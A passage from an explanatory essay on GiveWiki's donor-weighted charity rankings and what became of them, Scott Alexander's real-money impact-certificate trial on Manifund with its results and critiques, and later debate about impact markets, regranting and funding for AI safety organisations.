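GiveWiki was meant to find overlooked projects, but Drescher acknowledged that its top three recommendations were "heavily influenced by fund grants" and basically showed which projects were popular with grantmakers in effective altruism.

Only 36 of the 220 donors had supplied their own records. Drescher had taken the rest from public sources, including records of grants by Open Philanthropy, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the defunct Future Fund. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who gives heavily to AI safety, came first in the complete donor ranking, followed by Open Philanthropy and the Future Fund. These three had the largest weights even under the rank weighting.

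The records that donors supplied themselves were incomplete in a different way, because the GiveWiki team told scouts not to register donations they regretted. Registering one would have raised the support score of a project the scout no longer believed in. This was sensible for the recommendations, but it meant nobody could use the site to check how often a donor had been wrong.

Some of the recommended organisations were already receiving far more than GiveWiki could hope to send. Open Philanthropy's grants to FAR AI included $625,000 and $460,000 in general support and $645,750 for research projects. Grants this large make it doubtful that FAR AI belonged in an evaluation round for projects with small budgets. The Center for AI Safety, which was in the third tier in November, had received about $4 million in April 2023, according to Good Ventures' *Center for AI Safety*.

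An organisation that has received a large grant may still need more money. In October, Open Philanthropy gave the Center for AI Safety a further $1.9 million as an exit grant, to cover about a year of operations as its support ended. A donor might reasonably have seen that as a reason to give. GiveWiki's scores did not reflect such needs, but Drescher planned to require projects to publish fundraising goals the following year.

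GiveWiki's entry for the Alignment Research Center shows how past grants could mislead. The entry was for the organisation's Theory team, but some of the donations behind the score dated from before the organisation separated that team from Evals, which tested AI models for dangerous abilities. Drescher therefore advised readers to treat the recommendation as one for the whole organisation. The two teams' finances could differ greatly. *Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2023 H1 recs* (Austin, 2023) lists a grant of $3,247,000 for the Evals team alone, which is little evidence of whether the Theory team needed money.

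The Simon Institute is slightly better evidence for the ranking. Open Philanthropy granted it almost $1.5 million over two years. Longterm Wiki's *Simon Institute for Longterm Governance* dates the grant to April 2024, four months after GiveWiki ranked the institute second. But other funders had already supported the institute, and their grants had helped raise its rank. Nothing suggests that Open Philanthropy consulted the ranking.

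A list of projects that professional grantmakers trusted was still useful to a donor who knew nothing about the field, though the donor could have compiled it from the grantmakers' public records. GiveWiki had more to add where individual donors knew something that the funds did not. AI Safety Events should have been such a case. The project's evaluators thought highly of it, but GiveWiki could only ask its past supporters to come forward.

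Drescher offered three alternatives to readers who wanted less orthodox choices: the policy think tank Pour Demain, the Center for Reducing Suffering and the Center on Long-Term Risk. Each had a support score of 209, only a few points below the top, with little or no help from professional grantmakers in effective altruism. Open Philanthropy accounted for 29% of the influence on the Center on Long-Term Risk's score, Tallinn for 10% and seven other donors for the remaining 61%.

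These three are the best evidence that the method could reveal the views of smaller donors. But the sample is small, and the site had few self-registered donors. Two of the three also share an unusual focus on preventing extreme suffering in the far future, so their scores may partly reflect who happened to sign up. Drescher did not report whether any of the three was short of money or whether anyone gave to them because of the list.

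## What became of GiveWiki and impact certificates, late 2023 to 2026

### GiveWiki after the giving season

Drescher last posted about GiveWiki on the Effective Altruism Forum on 7 December 2023, to share the recommendations. Drescher started posting there again in August 2025, on other subjects, but never announced there that GiveWiki had closed.

The closest thing to an explanation is second-hand. In 2024 Sasha Cooper, a web developer, asked for $20,000 to build a database where individuals could pool their evaluations of charities. A reader asked how this would improve on GiveWiki, which Cooper had never heard of. This suggests that the site had limited reach, because Cooper had been a trustee of the EA Hotel for five years and GiveWiki's evaluators had ranked it third.

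In *Democratising charity evaluations*, Cooper then reported that the site's blog described evaluations as "suspended". Without new evaluations, donors could no longer raise their scores by backing projects that went on to succeed. None of the top three recommendations came with written reasons. After contacting Drescher, Cooper reported that the team was doing little development because too little money was going through the site.

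This fits the team's guess, which implied that GiveWiki was influencing about $70,000 of donations at the end of 2023. The money went straight to the projects, so it could not pay for the site. After hearing this, Cooper expected less interest in a new platform. Cooper had hoped that the response to the funding request, which raised $501, would show how much demand there was.

In spring 2026 Drescher was developing a mental health chatbot based on Google's Gemini model. In what appears to be a later version of Drescher's profile, Drescher is looking for grantmaking jobs in AI safety and lists the charity evaluator among past projects. Drescher still hopes to support the field partly through retroactive funding.

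### Scott Alexander's trial of real certificates

While Drescher was giving up on certificates, Scott Alexander tested them with real money. In March 2023 he and Manifold, a site where people bet play money on future events, promised to spend at least $20,000 on successful forecasting projects. Investors put $33,220 into 18 projects. About six months later, five judges, including Alexander, estimated what each project was worth, and Alexander offered to buy the certificates at the median estimate.

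The medians added up to $21,125, and only one project made its investors a profit. Alexander and Austin Chen, a founder of Manifold, then raised their bids for two projects they especially liked. This brought the total to $31,125 and the number of profitable projects to three.

| Project | Investment | Payment to those investors |
|---|---|---|
| Rationality classes at the University of Maryland | $300 | $7,500 |
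| Manifolio, a calculator for bets on Manifold | $4,000 | $6,900 |
| OPTIC, a student forecasting tournament (main investor only) | $3,306 | $6,072 |
| A study of forecasts about long-run effects | $3,000 | $2,000 |

Even with the higher bids, the investors as a group lost money. The founders had kept some of the certificates, so part of the $31,125 went to them. Investors had paid prices that valued the 18 projects at a total of $45,000, more than twice the sum of the medians.

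One of the higher bids went to Manifolio. Chen was an investor in the project, a judge and one of the final buyers, and its product served his own company. Alexander disclosed the conflict and allowed it, partly because this was a test and partly because Chen was still giving away more than he received.

Max Morawski's course on rationality and effective altruism was the big winner. Morawski expected about ten students and got 60. Benjamin Cosman had bought the whole certificate for $300 and made 25 times his money. Morawski had kept no share, so he got nothing from the sale, but Alexander invited him to request reimbursement for some of his other expenses. Investors had spent $32,920 on the other projects, and the judges' median valuations of those projects totaled $13,625.

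The judges knew how many students had attended, but not what they would do with their lives. Alexander made a rough estimate. If Morawski taught for three years and 5% of his students became committed members of the movement, that would be nine people, perhaps half of whom would have joined anyway. If one of the rest gave away a tenth of their income and another found a useful career, each might do $100,000 of good. Alexander concluded that the course might be worth $100,000, but distrusted the answer because the same reasoning would rank teaching above every other kind of grant. The final price of $7,500 still depended largely on a forecast of what the students would do.

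The problem was clearer with Devansh Mehta's project, an unfinished certificate market for investigative journalism in India. Four judges recommended fairly small sums. The fifth, Marcus Abramovitch, recommended $50,000, more than twice what the others had assigned to all 18 projects combined, because he saw a 5 to 10% chance that the work would be worth more than $1 million. Alexander used the median, $1,000, rather than the average, which was at least $10,000.

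Alexander felt he had failed Mehta, since the judges had ended up making a prediction after all. He offered Mehta and his main investor a choice between $1,000 immediately and whatever the project proved to be worth later, up to $10,000. A longer trial could have worked like the second option, by waiting to see what projects were worth. But investors who must wait years for a sale will want more compensation, and an early sale date favours projects that can show quick results.

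The Base Rate Times, which presents prediction market odds in the style of a newspaper, attracted no investors. Its founder had refused to sell at a valuation below $20,000, and he built it with his own money. The judges later valued it at $6,000, which would have put it second by the original medians. Alexander counted this against the market, because in an ordinary grants round the founder could have asked for a grant to cover his costs.

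I think the investors were right to refuse, since anyone who bought at the founder's price would have lost 70%. The weakness was that founders had to price their own work. Morawski asked for far too little, and the founder of the Base Rate Times asked for far too much. Manifund, the platform that Chen and Rachel Weinberg had built for the trial, considered making founders sell a standard 75% in future rounds and letting an auction set the price.

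Alexander gave the trial 4 out of 10. The market had worked, nobody had found a loophole that would make him pay without limit, and some of the projects were good. But he disagreed with many of the investors' choices. The largest investment, $8,000, subsidised betting on the prediction market Polymarket, and the judges could not see why Polymarket needed the subsidy.

Chen was kinder and gave 6 out of 10. He pointed out that a relative of the founder had supplied $7,400 of the Polymarket money. Without that money, investors spent about $26,000 on work worth $21,000 to $31,000. His correction is a little generous because it removes the relative's money but still counts the project's value. He also suspected that the restriction to wealthy accredited investors had kept out people with good judgement.

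One reader suggested that Alexander could have prevented the Polymarket investment by publishing a short first impression of every proposal. Alexander replied that his previous grants round had drawn 500 applications, and that commenting on all of them would take longer than choosing the winners.

Another reader pointed out that investors who do not know a funder's tastes will demand extra profit for the risk of misjudging them, so the funder pays for information he already had. With many buyers, differences in taste would tend to average out, and investors could concentrate on whether a project was good. Alexander's trial had one main budget, a fixed sale date and a cap on spending, and he called the market "in many ways fake". For a second version, he wanted established charities to consider buying certificates on the same terms as any other grant.

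### The 60- to 11,000-fold estimate

These results are a long way from the improvement that Drescher had once estimated by multiplying six guesses:

| Expected benefit | Guessed factor |
|---|---|
| More seed funding | 1 to 20 |
| Investors who can work across language barriers | 1 to 3 |
| Investors in different social circles | 1 to 10 |
| Projects that share staff and equipment | 1 to 10 |
| A larger pool of talent | 1 to 5 |
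| Funders with more time to research priorities | 1 to 10 |

The highest guesses for the six factors multiply to 300,000 and the lowest to 1. In Drescher's model, results below 60 or above 11,000 were unlikely, since all six factors would rarely be near the same end of their ranges. But if each factor were half as large as assumed, the product would be 64 times smaller, and the 60-fold gain at the low end would disappear. Drescher also acknowledged that the model left out rare disasters.

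Alexander's trial is mainly relevant to the first factor. Drescher's team had seen data suggesting that prize contests could attract investments of up to 50 times the prize money. Alexander's investors put in about $1.07 for each dollar he eventually paid. A higher ratio would have given projects more money, but investors would have lost more and had less reason to come back. Drescher expected new investors to replace those who left.

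Still, the trial could not refute the estimate. Nobody gave a similar sum to similar projects through ordinary grants, so there was nothing to compare the results with. The results also depended heavily on one course in Maryland. If it was worth $100,000 instead of $7,500, the 18 projects together were worth more than three times what investors had paid, even at the original medians for the rest. And a six-month trial among the readers of one blog could not show whether certificates would enlarge the pool of talent or give large foundations time for research.

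### Why Manifund turned to regranting

Manifund began as a charity through which people could donate their Manifold winnings, with a $500,000 grant from the Future Fund in 2022. It became a separate project to set up impact markets. But once investors had chosen their projects, its staff had nothing to do for six months except wait.

During that time Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked at the Future Fund, asked whether Manifund would organise regranting, in which a donor gives several people ("regrantors") a budget each and lets them choose the projects. He introduced the team to a willing donor in mid-2023. Manifund turned to regranting before the trial's results were in, so the results cannot have been the reason. Regranting draws on what individuals know about small projects, as GiveWiki tried to do. It needs neither certificates nor scores, but someone has to pick the regrantors.

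In 2026 Chen offered a session on the future of impact markets at a conference whose speakers included Paul Christiano and Alexander, but nobody signed up. Chen still considered impact markets the best way known to coordinate philanthropy on a large scale, but admitted that Manifund's plan to prove their value through small tests had not worked. At that size the markets were not worth the complication, because coordination takes a lot of work and few people have the skills of a good early-stage investor.

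An investor in a small project faces the same evaluation costs that deter foundations. The average project in Alexander's trial raised about $1,850, and a few hours of careful research could easily have cost more than an investor stood to gain. Friends of a founder may already know enough to decide without that research, so certificates are most likely to work when they are the investors. Chen also hoped that language models would make it cheaper to price unusual assets.

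### Ordinary shares instead of certificates

Chen thought that founders could get many of the same benefits by starting ordinary companies. They could also choose a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated social purpose alongside profit. Suppose a founder sets up a company to test AI systems for safety, and a small charitable fund buys 20% of it for $50,000. The company does its work. If the work turns out well, a large foundation has three ways to reward it:

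- It can pay the company a prize. If the company distributes $1 million of this to its shareholders, the small fund gets $200,000.
- It can buy the company's services, perhaps under a promise made in advance, and the shareholders benefit from the profits.
- It can invest at a higher valuation and offer to buy out early shareholders. At a valuation of $1 million, the small fund's 20% would again bring in $200,000.

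If the work fails, the foundation pays nothing and the small fund loses its $50,000. The sums are invented, and they leave out taxes and any later share issues that would dilute the fund's stake. As with certificates, the small fund is the seed investor and the foundation is the retroactive funder.

Company law already has rules for who owns what and who gets paid, and founders would avoid the commitments that had put them off Drescher's certificates. But shares cover everything a company does, so they are a clumsy way to reward a single paper or course. They also protect investors from losses beyond their stake, so the objection about harmful gambles remains. Most importantly, someone still has to want to pay for the results.

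Existing non-profits cannot sell shares in themselves. Chen noted that much of the best AI safety work happens in non-profits, including METR, which evaluates AI models, and the training programme MATS. To include them, he wanted to begin with demonstrations in pretend money, for which Manifund would publish its own calculations of impact. He might start by comparing funds before individual charities. This plan is close to GiveWiki's first two phases and also needs evaluators whom donors trust.

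### The prospect of new money

Chen thought it was time to return to impact markets because large amounts of money made in AI were about to reach philanthropy. In Manifund's *Twelve essays we liked on EA funding, SF fieldbuilding, and decision-relevant forecasting*, he quotes an essay by Sophie Kim and Ady Mehta on the seven co-founders of the AI company Anthropic, who have all pledged to donate 80% of their wealth. At the company's valuation at the time, the pledges were worth $37.8 billion, nearly ten times everything Coefficient Giving had ever given away.

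Chen argued that markets already coordinate trillions of dollars in the technology industry and can solve allocation problems that central planning cannot. New donors might become the retroactive funders that Drescher could not find, and larger rewards would make careful research worth an investor's time. But the new donors' wealth could also make ordinary grants easier to get, and founders who can get a grant at the start need investors less.

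A reader objected to Chen's account that most of the work an impact market paid for would have happened anyway, and that people would have little incentive to do good work unless they were sure somebody would pay. Earlier experience supports both objections. In Drescher's 2022 contest, 17 of the 20 posts already existed, and the Base Rate Times went ahead without investors. Alexander described his offer to buy certificates as a one-time event and warned that there might never be another working impact market. Chen guessed that the final buyer would be God, or a future superintelligent AI that shared human goals.

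The reader proposed three remedies. A market could serve only a small group, such as the graduates of one fellowship, so that its members would know who would pay. Funders could give their most successful grantees extra money to use as they liked. Funders could also pay generously for large pieces of work that people had finished before applying.

Chen found all three reasonable. He worried that a small enough market would just be a prize, and he hoped for a single system that could reward good work in any field. He thought Coefficient Giving was already moving towards the second idea, though ideally it would also repay early funders. Manifund had little money of its own to spend, but he was willing to help if a donor wanted to make large retroactive payments.
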